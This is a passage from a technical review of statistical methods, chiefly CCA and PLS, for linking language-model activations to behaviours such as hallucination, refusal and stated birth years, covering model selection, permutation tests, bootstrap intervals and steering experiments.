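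Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, simulated the problem with two blocks of 1,000 columns each. The blocks shared one signal, and each also had a private signal and noise. When they kept one principal component per block, PCA retained the shared signal poorly whenever the private one was stronger, however many rows there were. Keeping two components mostly fixed this. With 30 private signals per block, PCA retained the shared signal poorly even when the private signals were weaker than before. PLS and ridge CCA recovered the shared signal almost perfectly in the simulations with one private signal per block, even with 300 rows.

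PLS did well in that simulation because the private signals had no link to the other block. With enough rows, their covariance with it is close to zero, so PLS gives them little weight. PLS did badly in the two-unit example because the sum of the units has a weak link to the behaviour, and its large variance gives it a larger covariance with the behaviour than the difference has. Activations are probably more like the two-unit example, since a dominant component that reflects, for example, the topic or length of a prompt is unlikely to be completely unrelated to behaviour.

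### Choosing k

Many researchers keep enough principal components to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 70%. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* criticises this as a rule of thumb that works only in particular cases. This rule could work very badly on activations. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one component has about 99% of the variance if the units are centred but not scaled, so a 95% rule would leave CCA with a single column.

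The correlation in the training rows can't guide the choice of k either, because every estimated canonical correlation rises or stays the same as k increases. The same paper illustrates this with 30 rows and 20 columns per block. Three pairs of signals were correlated between the blocks, and each block also had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components gave the best estimates of the true correlations. With more than five, CCA overestimated them, and with fewer it underestimated them because PCA had discarded some of the correlated signal. The best k therefore has to be large enough to include the unrelated signals that are stronger than the correlated ones, and activations could contain hundreds of such unrelated signals.

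Helmer and colleagues kept 100 components per block in their main analysis but advise against using any fixed number. For the Human Connectome Project, an automatic method selected 68 components for the brain data and 32 for behaviour, which gave more stable weights and higher cross-validated correlations. In the UK Biobank, the correlation rose strongly with the number of behavioural components up to about 10. The correlation levelled off at about 20 to 40 brain components for CCA but only 5 to 10 for PLS, probably because low-variance components hardly affect PLS scores.

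Keeping fewer components may weaken the correlation with the behaviours, so it does not always reduce the number of rows needed. Suppose the true correlation with the five behaviours is 0.3 with 20 components and 0.5 with 100. By the approximation in the previous section, CCA would need about 1,200 rows with 20 components and 1,500 with 100. If the correlation with 100 components were only 0.4, CCA would need about 2,600 rows.

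The way k is chosen can also change the conclusions. Mihalik, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-behaviour modes of covariation in healthy and clinically depressed young people*, studied 306 people, with 60,378 brain connections in one block and 364 behavioural measures in the other. Choosing k with a method based on shuffled rows gave 25 components per block and two significant links, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.58. Choosing it with a method based on held-out people gave 10 components and only one link. The two analyses ranked the variables similarly overall, but only 11 of the 40 behavioural measures with the strongest loadings were the same in both, and the brain connections overlapped just as little. Unrelated blocks with 306 rows and 25 columns each would give a first correlation of a little over 0.5, so the fragility of the second link is not surprising.

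It is natural to choose k by its score on held-out rows, but the final result must then come from different rows. Suppose a researcher tries 20 values of k and reports the best correlation in the 200 test rows. If there were no true link, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the largest of 20 independent correlations would average about 0.13. Neighbouring values of k give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero. The researcher should choose k by splitting the training rows again, and use the test rows only once, for the final result.

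Fitting PCA on all 1,000 rows is a milder form of leakage. PCA does not use the behavioural scores, so this cannot by itself create a correlation in the test rows when there is no link between activations and behaviour. But if there is a link, the retained subspace will fit the test prompts better than it would fit new ones, and the test correlation may be too high.

### Ridge CCA

Instead of dropping low-variance directions, ridge CCA reduces their influence. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) replaces Rxx with

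(1 − c)Rxx + cI,

where I is the identity matrix and c is between 0 and 1, and does the same to Ryy. Setting c to 0 in both blocks gives CCA, and setting it to 1 gives PLS. Other papers add a constant to the diagonal without shrinking Rxx, as in *Canonical Correlation Analysis in high dimensions with structured regularization* (2020). That version approaches PLS as the constant grows, which is how *Pyrcca* (2015), a paper on CCA software for brain imaging, describes the relation between the two methods.

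With one behaviour, the weight along eigenvector k becomes eₖ′r/((1 − c)λₖ + c). When λₖ is large, this differs little from the CCA weight. When λₖ is close to zero, the denominator is close to c, so the weight no longer grows without limit. The matrix has an inverse for any c above 0, so ridge CCA works even with more units than rows. It also gives exact duplicates equal weights.

In the original two-unit example, replacing Rxx with 0.9Rxx + 0.1I lowers the correlation between the units from 0.98 to 0.882. The sample in which A and B had correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the behaviour now gives weights of about 0.35 and 0.18, instead of 0.75 and −0.25. The next table compares the methods on this example and on the one where the behaviour is linked to the difference between the units. The weights come directly from the formulas, before any rescaling of the scores.

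| Method | Weights (A, B), first sample | Weights (A, B), second sample | Correlation when the link is in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (c = 0) | 0.75, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ridge CCA, c = 0.1 | 0.35, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Ridge CCA, c = 0.5 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.24 |
| PLS (c = 1) | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.15 |
| PCA with one component, then CCA | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10 |

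A small ridge penalty removes the spurious negative weight and keeps most of the low-variance link, which PCA loses. The weights are still not fully stable, because A and B swap places between the samples. A larger penalty makes them steadier but loses more of the link. Ridge CCA is therefore a safer default than PCA when the researcher does not know where in the activations the link lies, although PCA would be better for a behaviour that depends only on high-variance components.

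Rescaling the units changes the result of ridge CCA, as it does with PLS. The singular values are also no longer the correlations between the scores, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out, so the researcher has to compute those correlations separately.

Choosing the size of the penalty raises the same problem as choosing k. *A cross-cohort replicable and heritable latent dimension* (Nicolaisen-Sobesky, Mihalik and colleagues, 2022) handled it in a study of brain structure and behaviour by choosing the model on inner splits of the data and evaluating it on outer splits. The study also removed the effects of age and gender without leaking information from test rows into training rows. The younger of its two cohorts had 1,047 people and 671 columns, about 1.6 samples per feature, which is far too few for ordinary CCA. The correlations in the outer splits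 were between 0.25 and 0.41, and the behavioural loadings correlated at 0.72 with those from a separate cohort of 601 people. These results are encouraging, but loadings are easier to reproduce than weights, particularly when a strong penalty brings the method close to PLS.

### Sparse CCA

Sparse CCA usually uses an L1 penalty, like the probes in the study of hallucination neurons, so most of its weights are exactly zero. A list of 20 neurons is much easier to work with than 4,096 small weights. But redundant units cause the same problem here. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, explain that the method tends to keep only one variable from a highly correlated group, even when every variable in the group is part of the true link. Their proof that the method avoids selecting irrelevant variables requires those variables to correlate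 only weakly with the relevant ones.

They suggest keeping one representative of each correlated group, adding a ridge-like penalty that encourages the method to select correlated variables together, or defining groups in advance and selecting whole groups. The last option might link a cluster of 30 neurons to refusal. This result is less specific than naming one neuron, but it is more likely to hold in the next sample.

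Wu and colleagues note that a popular software package for sparse CCA treats the columns within each block as uncorrelated, which makes it closer to a sparse form of PLS. They applied it to gene activity data with 30 samples and highly correlated genes. The first two components were almost the same, with correlations above 0.90 between their scores, while their own method found two distinct components.

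In one test of sparse CCA, the team linked text embeddings of newsgroup posts to the words in the posts. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. One analysis used 3,000 documents and 1,000 words. Several components matched recognisable topics, and one separated posts about computer hardware from those about operating systems and graphics. This shows that sparse CCA can find meaningful links in a model's internal representations, but the test linked them to the text and not to the model's behaviour. The team also interpreted the components using the weights for words, which have meanings of their own.

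Sparse weights on the activations are harder to justify. A link that involves ten residual-stream coordinates would involve nearly all of them after a rotation of the axes, and the original axes of the residual stream are only slightly special. Sparsity is a more reasonable assumption for neurons and SAE features.

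## Testing whether a link between activations and behaviour is real

Suppose CCA finds a component that links a pattern of units to bluffing. A researcher might draw several conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence. Concluding that activations and behaviour are related in some way requires a permutation test, and concluding that the component would predict bluffing on new prompts requires testing it on prompts left out of the fit. Treating the weight on unit 17 as informative about that unit requires intervals for the weights, and concluding that the pattern makes the model bluff requires an experiment that changes the activations.

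### Permutation tests

Noise alone can produce a sizeable correlation, such as the 0.36 expected earlier for 1,000 prompts, 100 principal components and five behaviours. A permutation test measures this baseline in the researcher's own data:

1. Run the analysis and record the first canonical correlation (or, for PLS, the first singular value).
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, keeping the five scores in each row together. This breaks the link between the blocks but preserves the correlations within each block.
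3. Run the analysis again, repeating every step that used the behavioural scores, and record the new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 998 times.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

The researcher doesn't need to repeat PCA on the activations after each shuffle, because shuffling Y leaves X unchanged. But if the number of components was chosen by how well they predicted behaviour, the researcher must choose it again after each shuffle.

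Shuffling all of Y simulates data with no links, which is the wrong comparison for a second component when the first link is real. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*, showed that this simple test gives too many false positives for every component after the first. For example, suppose the data contain one strong link and otherwise only noise. The second canonical correlation is then roughly the largest that CCA can find in the noise. In shuffled data, the second canonical correlation is only the second largest that CCA can find in noise, which tends to be smaller, so the original one looks more significant than it should.

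To fix this, Winkler and colleagues replace the original columns with CCA scores. If one block has more columns, they add further columns to its scores so that no variation is lost. To test component k, they shuffle only the scores from k onwards. They then set each component's p-value to the largest found up to and including that component. If the first three p-values are 0.001, 0.20 and 0.03, they become 0.001, 0.20 and 0.20, so a weaker component can't be significant when a stronger one isn't.

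Regressing out a nuisance variable, such as prompt length, makes the residuals in different rows depend on one another. The rows are then no longer interchangeable, so a simple permutation test gives too many false positives. Winkler and colleagues correct this by transforming the residuals into a smaller set of rows that are interchangeable.

### Permutation tests for PLS

Brain researchers who use PLS usually also rotate the components from each shuffle to match the original ones as closely as possible, which is called a Procrustes rotation. *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data* (Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on simulated blocks of 90 and 10 columns, with between 10 and 10,000 rows. In random data with no link, tests without the rotation rarely found a link, while tests with it nearly always found the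 first component significant, except that a version rotating only the smaller block made fewer errors in small samples.

The rotation causes these errors because the first component of the shuffled data already has the largest possible covariance, so rotating it can only move covariance to later components. This makes it easier for the first original component to pass the test and harder for the later ones. A significant first component from such a test is therefore almost no evidence of a link.

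Even without the rotation, too many components may pass the test. Danyluik and colleagues related brain measures to 17 lifestyle risk factors in 28,804 people from the UK Biobank. All 17 components were significant in the unrotated test, but the different tests agreed on only the first five. After the fourth component, stability between random halves of the data varied much more. Nobody knows how many real links these data contain, so the later components could be false positives or real links too weak to matter. Danyluik and colleagues recommend reporting the covariance explained and the split-half stability as well as the p-value. McIntosh recommends much the same, after finding significant components that were not reproducible.

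### Predicting new prompts

To test prediction, a researcher can divide the 1,000 prompts into five groups, called folds. Each fold of 200 prompts serves once as test data, and the researcher uses the other 800 to estimate everything in the analysis: the averages and standard deviations, the correction for nuisance variables, the principal components, the number of components, and the weights. The researcher then computes the correlation between the X and Y scores of the 200 test prompts. Averaging the five correlations is safer than pooling the scores, because the signs of the scores can differ between folds.

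Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, use a similar separation in a study of brain connections and 11 cognitive tasks. They estimated the nuisance correction and 250 principal components on half of their 5,937 participants, then applied both to the other half and ran CCA there.

Including test prompts in an analysis step biases the result most when that step uses the behavioural scores. Suppose a researcher has 4,096 uncorrelated units and a behaviour that is pure noise, and uses all 1,000 prompts to select the 100 units most correlated with it. If the researcher then fits PLS on 800 prompts and tests it on the other 200, the "held-out" correlation will be about 0.57, because the selection has already used the test prompts. Selecting the units separately within each training set of 800 would make the expected correlation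 zero.

### Testing components one at a time

The correlations from different splits are not independent, because the splits reuse the same rows. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki allow for this in a test for PLS regression with one behaviour. They split the rows into random halves, typically 50 times, fit one component on one half, and correlate its predictions with the behaviour in the other. They then apply the Fisher transformation, which makes correlations more nearly normally distributed, and calculate

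t = z̄ / (S√(1/J + n₂/n₁)).

Here z̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the transformed correlations, J is the number of splits, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test rows. An ordinary t-test leaves out n₂/n₁, as if every split used new data. With 50 splits into equal halves, including this term makes the standard error about seven times as large. In simulations with no link, the ordinary test falsely detected one about 40% of the time.

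To test a second component, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki subtract the first component's contribution from the activations and the behaviour, then repeat the procedure on what remains. They continue until a component fails. A false positive can occur only if the earliest component without a real link passes, so the chance of any false positive stays at 5% if each test is valid. They prove this for a version with a single split, where all components come from the training half. For repeated splits, their evidence comes from simulations that removed at most three components.

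They recommend the repeated-split test only with at least 25 rows and a stable rank of at least 3. The stable rank is the total variance of the standardised units divided by the variance of their first principal component:

stable rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / λ₁.

A stable rank of 3 means that the first component has a third of the variance. If the first component has nearly all of the variance, every training half gives almost the same direction, apart from its sign. The 50 splits then mostly re-measure the correlation between that direction and the behaviour in the full sample, and the t distribution no longer describes the results well.

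The errors were modest at the usual thresholds. In simulations with a stable rank of about 1.1, the test's false positive rate was about 4% at the 5% level but up to 1.9% at the 1% level, so very small p-values are the least trustworthy. When data fail the rule, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use a permutation test instead. They keep the splits fixed, shuffle the behaviour scores the same way in every split, and compare the average transformed correlation with the original. This test had false positive rates of 4.2% to 5.7% at the 5% level in every design. It is exact only for the first component, so they recommend the single-split version for later ones.

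### Activations dominated by one direction

Some activation blocks will fail the stable rank rule. The stable rank cannot exceed the participation ratio, which Quemy found to be 1.02 in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so that block would fail if its units were only centred. But the rule applies to standardised units, so the researcher has to compute the stable rank for the block in use.

Such dominance can come from a massive activation, an extremely large value that appears at a few tokens, often the first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a single token with a large enough activation vector can make one direction dominate a block whose rows are tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the vector for this token kept nearly the same length and direction across inputs and across the middle layers.

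This could also affect blocks with one row per prompt. Averaging over tokens divides the nearly constant vector by the number of tokens, so the average for a 50-token prompt contains four times as much of it as the average for a 200-token prompt. The first principal component might then mostly reflect prompt length. Leaving that token out of the average avoids the problem.

### What a significant component means

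A significant first component is evidence that the activations predict the behaviour better than chance. If a later component is significant, that is evidence that the component correlates with what the earlier ones left unexplained. Neither result identifies the concept a component represents or shows that the component is a separate cause of the behaviour.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used word embeddings to predict how pleasant people had rated 13,365 English words. Going from two components to four raised the share of variance explained in held-out words only from 0.601 to 0.625, but the third component had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ and the fourth about 10⁻¹¹. In a simulation with the same embeddings, the outcome depended on a single direction, yet a standard rule for choosing the number of components most often gave six. With uncorrelated columns, it most often gave two.

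Most of their experiments used word embeddings, near-infrared spectra and simulated data, and none used probes on a network's internal activations or directions from sparse autoencoders. The permutation test should also be valid for these if the rows are independent, because its validity does not depend on what the columns measure. The accuracy of the faster test is less certain.

### Intervals for individual weights

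A component can predict well even if its individual weights are unreliable, as in the earlier example of two units with a correlation of 0.98. Bootstrap intervals can reveal this. Kessler and Levina calculate them for CCA as follows:

1. Draw as many rows as the dataset contains, with replacement, and run CCA on them.
2. Match the new components to the original ones and correct their signs.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
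4. For each weight, take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

Without sign correction, a weight that is consistently about 0.5 could appear as 0.5 in half the samples and −0.5 in the rest, so its interval would include zero. Components can also swap places between bootstrap samples if their canonical correlations are close, such as 0.31 and 0.29, and the intervals would then mix weights from different components. Kessler and Levina use the cosines between the original and bootstrap weights to find the best overall matching, giving more influence to components with higher canonical correlations.

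A Procrustes rotation is too flexible for this purpose because it can mix components to make them resemble the originals, which hides real variation and makes the intervals too narrow. Kessler and Levina found that intervals based on a normal distribution also missed the true weights too often when the canonical correlation was small. Their own method performed well for weights that were truly zero, but when the correlation was 0.2, its intervals often missed the true values of nonzero weights, usually by falling too close to zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore better evidence that a unit's weight is nonzero than of how large the weight is.

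In the two-unit example with 100 rows, the first sample gave least-squares weights of 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. The 95% intervals would run from about −0.1 to 1.6 for A and from about −1.1 to 0.6 for B. Both include zero, so the researcher could not conclude that B's contribution is negative.

Narrow intervals can still be misleading, for example if PCA has forced A and B to have equal weights. A bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, or about 632 of 1,000 prompts. With that many prompts, CCA on 700 components would fit perfectly in every bootstrap sample, and the intervals would be meaningless.

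### Renaming the axes

Researchers sometimes rotate several components to make them easier to interpret. Varimax, a common method, is designed to give each component a few large loadings and many small ones. Rotation doesn't change the predictions, because the regression coefficients rotate to match the new scores, as the CCA weights did when PCA returned rotated components.

Any p-value for the components' joint predictions therefore stays the same too. But rotation changes the individual axes, and Lenartowicz and Plisiecki stress that a rotated axis has no p-value of its own. In one simulation, the second rotated axis was still related to the outcome, but its cosine with the second direction they had built into the data was at most 0.29. If a researcher rotates two components and names the resulting axes "bluffing" and "hedging", the components' joint significance does not support either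 name.

### Rows that are not independent

All of these tests assume that rows are independent, or at least exchangeable when no link exists. Rows from language models often violate this. Suppose a researcher uses 200 tokens from each of 1,000 prompts, with one refusal score per prompt. If the X scores of two tokens from the same prompt correlate at 0.2, the standard deviation of the correlation with refusal across samples will be about 6.4 times what it would be with 200,000 independent rows. Shuffling individual rows doesn't reproduce this extra variation, so chance correlations look highly significant.

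Random splits fail for a similar reason. If tokens from one prompt appear in both the training and test data, the analysis can succeed by fitting features specific to that prompt. Paraphrases of one question cause the same problem. Keeping all related rows in the same fold prevents this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does so when it tests how well activations predict whether an answer is correct. Any inner splits used to choose settings must follow the same groups, and a bootstrap should resample whole groups.

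Permutation tests also need to keep related rows together. If every question has five paraphrases, the researcher can move the five rows of Y together from one question to another. If the rows are tokens and each prompt has a single score, it is simpler to pool each prompt's tokens into one row and shuffle those rows. Shuffling paraphrases within each question tests only whether changes in wording affect activations and behaviour together.

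Checkpoints from one training run are harder to handle because they all belong to the same group. Activations and behaviour both change gradually during training, so they can be highly correlated without being related in any other way. If two unrelated quantities each change by an independent random amount from one checkpoint to the next, their correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and saving more checkpoints does not reduce it. For 100 independent rows, the standard deviation would be 0.10.

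Holding out later checkpoints does not help much, since the same training trends may continue in them. Shuffling checkpoints removes the trend from the behaviour, so the shuffled correlations are too small for a fair comparison. A better test uses matching checkpoints from several independent runs. Swapping complete behavioural records between runs preserves the shared trend and tests whether runs with unusual activations also behave unusually. Five runs allow 120 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Three runs allow only six, which is too few for a result to be significant at the 5% level.

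### From prediction to cause

A direction can predict a behaviour on new prompts without helping to produce it. If a model hallucinates more on medical questions, a direction that represents medical topics will predict hallucination, but the cause may be something else, such as a lack of training data on medicine. CCA can also give weight to units that only help it cancel noise, as it did with unit B in the earlier three-unit example.

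To test for a causal effect, researchers can change the activations while the model runs and measure how its behaviour changes. Steering, a common method, adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations. In the three-unit example, adding the CCA weights would lower B, while adding the loadings would raise all three units, as happens naturally when the model hallucinates more. With one behaviour, the loadings are proportional to the PLS weights, so PLS may provide a better steering vector even when CCA predicts better.

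*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives some support for this. It compared 14 directions, ranging from a probe's direction to the difference between average activations with and without a concept. This difference is proportional to the PLS weights when the behaviour is yes-or-no and the units are centred. The probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference and steered weakly. But some intermediate directions steered sentiment more strongly than the difference did, with 1.29 and 1.51 times its effect in two models.

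Other studies have found the same gap between prediction and control. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as to answer both in JSON and in plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of several probes scored 0.530. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large effects on later computation. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and the probes detected concepts almost as well as before. The unrestricted probes had evidently relied partly on directions that predicted the concept but had little effect on the output.

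A change in output is not enough to show that a direction controls a particular behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction related to correct answers. The outputs changed, but not in the intended way, though all the evaluations were small. The test must also measure the model's behaviour. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) acknowledges that its steering experiments measured changes in a classifier's performance instead of the text the model generated. Adding a probe's weights to the activations raises the probe's score by construction, whether or not the model acts differently.

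A good experiment estimates the direction on one set of prompts, steers the model along it on another, and compares the effect with those of random directions of the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* did this with a PLS direction. If only the chosen direction changes the behaviour as predicted, that is good evidence that it can influence the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it, because steering can push activations outside their usual range. A failed experiment does not prove that the direction is irrelevant, because redundant units may still carry a signal that the researcher has removed from one group of units.

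## What PLS and CCA have shown about language model behaviour

Most of the studies described here use PLS regression to predict one outcome at a time, such as a hallucination score or the year of birth a model gives for a person. They have found directions in the activations that predict the outcome, and several have changed a model's answers by editing those directions. But because Y has only one column, none of them can show whether several behaviours share a component, which is the main reason to use a two-block method. The one CCA study compares a model's representations with the words in its input, not with its behaviour.

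### Predicting hallucinated summaries

Suresh and colleagues tested whether a model's activations on an article predict how much the model will invent when it summarises that article. Each row of their data was one of 1,006 articles from a public hallucination benchmark. Gemma 2B-IT wrote the summaries at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely token. X contained the maximum of each of 16,384 SAE features across the article's tokens, and Y was the rating model's hallucination score.

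The team fitted a separate four-component PLS regression at each of five layers and tested each one with 10-fold cross-validation. Layer 11 gave the best result, with a held-out R² of 0.271. Its predictions had 27.1% less squared error than always guessing the average score, and correlated with the true scores at about 0.52 or more. The same features correctly predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At layer 18, predictions of the score were no better than chance.

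The paper reports an R² of 0.271 ± 0.010 for the best of five layers. Choosing that layer after seeing the results makes the R² slightly too high, but probably by no more than 0.03. The margin of error is harder to interpret, because each fold contains only about 100 articles and R² would typically vary by about 0.08 between folds of that size. The 0.010 probably describes something else, such as the variation between repeated runs of the cross-validation.

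Having sixteen times as many columns as rows is less of a problem here than it would be in CCA. With one behaviour and standardised columns, a feature's weight in the first PLS component depends only on its own correlation with the score. With 1,006 rows, that correlation has a standard error of about 0.03. If none of the features were related to hallucination and all were normally distributed, the largest of the 16,384 correlations would be about 0.13. Features with much larger correlations would therefore probably reappear in a new sample. The later components are less certain because they also depend on how the features correlate with each other.

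The held-out result is good evidence that something about the article, visible in the activations before the model starts writing, predicts hallucination. It could simply be the article's length. A long article gives every feature more chances to reach a high value, so the maxima in X partly measure length, and long articles may also be harder to summarise faithfully. This relationship would hold in the test folds too, so cross-validation can't rule out length as the explanation. Comparing the result with a prediction from length and topic alone would show how much the SAE features add.

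One of the team's side experiments shows why such a baseline matters. They used an image model's features to predict which images the model would mislabel. PLS on the pattern of features reached an AUROC of 0.645, no better than the 0.648 reached by a classifier that used only the number of active features.

### Other hallucination benchmarks

Suresh and colleagues also used their method to predict whether the model's answers to shorter questions would be wrong. The next table gives the AUROC for PLS at two layers and for the best of the existing methods they compared it with.

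| Benchmark | PLS, layer 1 | PLS, layer 11 | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers (BLEU score) | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.539 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (one correct answer) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.689 |
| CoQA (exact match) | 0.529 | 0.539 | 0.664 |

The paper says that PLS significantly outperforms the other methods on every benchmark except CoQA, a set of conversational questions. On TriviaQA, however, the lead is only 0.019, while the results varied by 0.026 to 0.029 between folds. The comparison also favours PLS because it learns from examples with known outcomes and the existing methods don't. One of them just measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. An ordinary regularised probe trained on the same features would be a closer comparison.

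One practical advantage of PLS is that it needs only the question, while the other methods need at least part of the answer. A developer could use it to flag a risky question before the model responds, although at an AUROC of 0.6 it would raise many false alarms.

The results for layer 1 also weaken the paper's explanation of hallucination. Suresh and colleagues argue that models hallucinate when their middle layers activate concepts that the input doesn't support. They base this partly on an experiment in which shuffling text made a small language model's middle layers activate many more features. Shuffling single words raised the average at layer 9 from 68 to 149. But layer 1 predicted wrong answers about as well as layer 11 did on three of the four benchmarks. Features this early in the model probably reflect the words of the question more than any concept the model has wrongly inferred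 from them.

### Suppressing ten features

To test for a causal effect, the team ranked the features at layer 11 by their "variable importance in projection". This measure averages a feature's squared weights over the four components, giving more influence to components that explain more of the hallucination score. They then set the top ten features to zero while the model processed each article and generated new summaries.

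An SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly, so replacing them with its output would normally change more than the ten features. The team added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so removing the ten features was the only direct change to the activations.

The reported effect is for the 252 articles whose original summaries had the highest hallucination scores. Their average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is a large drop, but the design makes some drop likely whichever features the team had chosen. An average of 0.91 can rise by at most 0.09 but has much more room to fall. The model's first attempts at these articles also went unusually badly, so after any edit that changes the wording, the new summary will often be better simply because it is a second attempt.

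Suppressing ten random features that are equally active on the same articles would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such control. It would also help to know whether suppression made the other 754 summaries worse.

The choice of features has problems too. Because the importance measure squares the weights, a feature associated with less hallucination can rank as high as one associated with more. The 252 articles also came from the set the team used to fit PLS, so the experiment doesn't test the chosen features on new articles. Repeating the selection on random halves of the articles would show whether the same ten features rank highest each time. Cavus and colleagues ran a similar check on their hallucination neurons and found only moderate agreement.

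The paper prints a few of the new summaries. One original summary gave a made-up completion date for a review of care homes in Wales, and the new version avoids the mistake mainly by saying less. The new summary of a story about a boy with cancer, however, is longer and more specific than the original. Scoring how much of the article each summary covers would show which change is more typical. The experiment shows that removing these features changes what the model writes, but not that they are especially responsible for hallucination.

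### Years of birth and other numbers

An earlier study, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), used PLS on a behaviour that is much easier to measure, models' answers to numeric questions such as the year a person was born or the population of a town. For each of six properties, the study sampled 1,000 well-known people or places. X was the model's hidden state (its residual-stream activations) at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, which gave 5,120 columns for Llama 2 13B. Y was the number the model gave, whether or not it was correct, so Y measured the model's behaviour.

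They fitted PLS regressions with increasing numbers of components. These are the results for Llama 2 13B.

| Property | Highest R² | Components at the highest R² | Components for 95% of the highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

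These values seem to come from people and places left out of the fit, because adding components can never lower R² on the rows used for fitting, yet the best value for birth year came at only seven components. PLS also failed to predict the answers when the researchers shuffled them or replaced the activations with random values. The three other models they tested, Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, gave similar results, with elevation always the hardest property to predict.

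Regression on principal components needed many more components to do as well. An earlier study by Gurnee and Tegmark used 50 to 100 of them for similar properties. The difference would make sense if birth year accounts for little of the variation in activations between people's names, because the principal components that contain it would then rank low.

### Counting components

The component counts are not evidence that models use more than one dimension for a numeric property. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that models store these properties in subspaces of low dimension, but more than one, because they read the number of components as the number of dimensions the model uses.

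When Y has one column, PLS regression predicts it with a weighted sum of the component scores. Each score is itself a weighted sum of the units, so the prediction is also a weighted sum of the units. For birth year, a single direction in the 5,120-dimensional space therefore gives an R² of 0.91. PLS needed seven components to find it because the units are correlated, as in the simulation by Lenartowicz and Plisiecki described earlier.

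The counts are still useful as an upper limit, and Heinzerling and Inui treat them that way when they compare PLS with PCA. The counts show that a small subspace is enough to predict the answer, but not that the model needs more than one dimension to represent it.

### Editing the numbers

Heinzerling and Inui then tested whether the directions affect the model's output. For each property, they took 100 new people or places and added multiples of one PLS direction to the activations, at up to four tokens around the name and in five neighbouring layers. They used 80 multiples, from strongly negative to strongly positive. If the direction controls the property, larger multiples should produce larger numbers in the output. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values.

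Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. Adding the first component at full strength changed the answer to 1941, and subtracting it changed the answer to 1815. The answers did not change steadily between these years, because some weaker subtractions gave 1619. The fifth component gave the smoothest progression, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for the first. This example covers only one person, but it suggests that the component with the highest covariance need not be the best one for steering.

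The edits could also produce absurd answers. An edit along the population direction raised the model's figure for Zittau, a town in Germany, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. The model may have given a number common in its training data, since 7.5 billion was once the world's population.

Across the 100 test cases, the average correlation for Llama 2 13B was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation had the highest of these correlations but the lowest R² in the table, so how well a property can be predicted is a poor guide to how easily an edit can change it.

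These results are stronger evidence of causation than those of the suppression experiment, because PLS predicted in advance whether the numbers would rise or fall. PLS regression chooses the signs of its weights so that a higher score goes with a higher value of the property. Adding a random direction would be as likely to lower the numbers as to raise them. Across nine properties, the correlations for Llama 2 13B averaged 0.85 and varied little.

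Whether each direction is specific to its property is much less clear. The researchers also asked about properties they had not targeted. In Llama 2 13B, an edit along the birth-year direction changed the stated year of death too, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this makes sense, since people born later usually die later. But the averages suggest a more general effect:

| Model | Effect on the targeted property | Effect on other properties |
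|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, shifting activations along a "birth year" direction affects other numeric properties almost as much as birth years. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model's numeric properties may share a subspace for small and large numbers in general. PLS can pick out such a shared direction because it finds directions that covary with birth year, and a direction that represents the size of any number would do so. Putting several properties into Y at once would be one way to separate what they share from what is specific to each, but the study analysed them one at a time.

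### Comparing two people

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models also use these directions for reasoning. They asked models questions such as whether the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. They started with 5,000 people or places for each of three properties (birth year, death year and latitude), removed those the model did not know, and built 5,000 comparisons from the rest.

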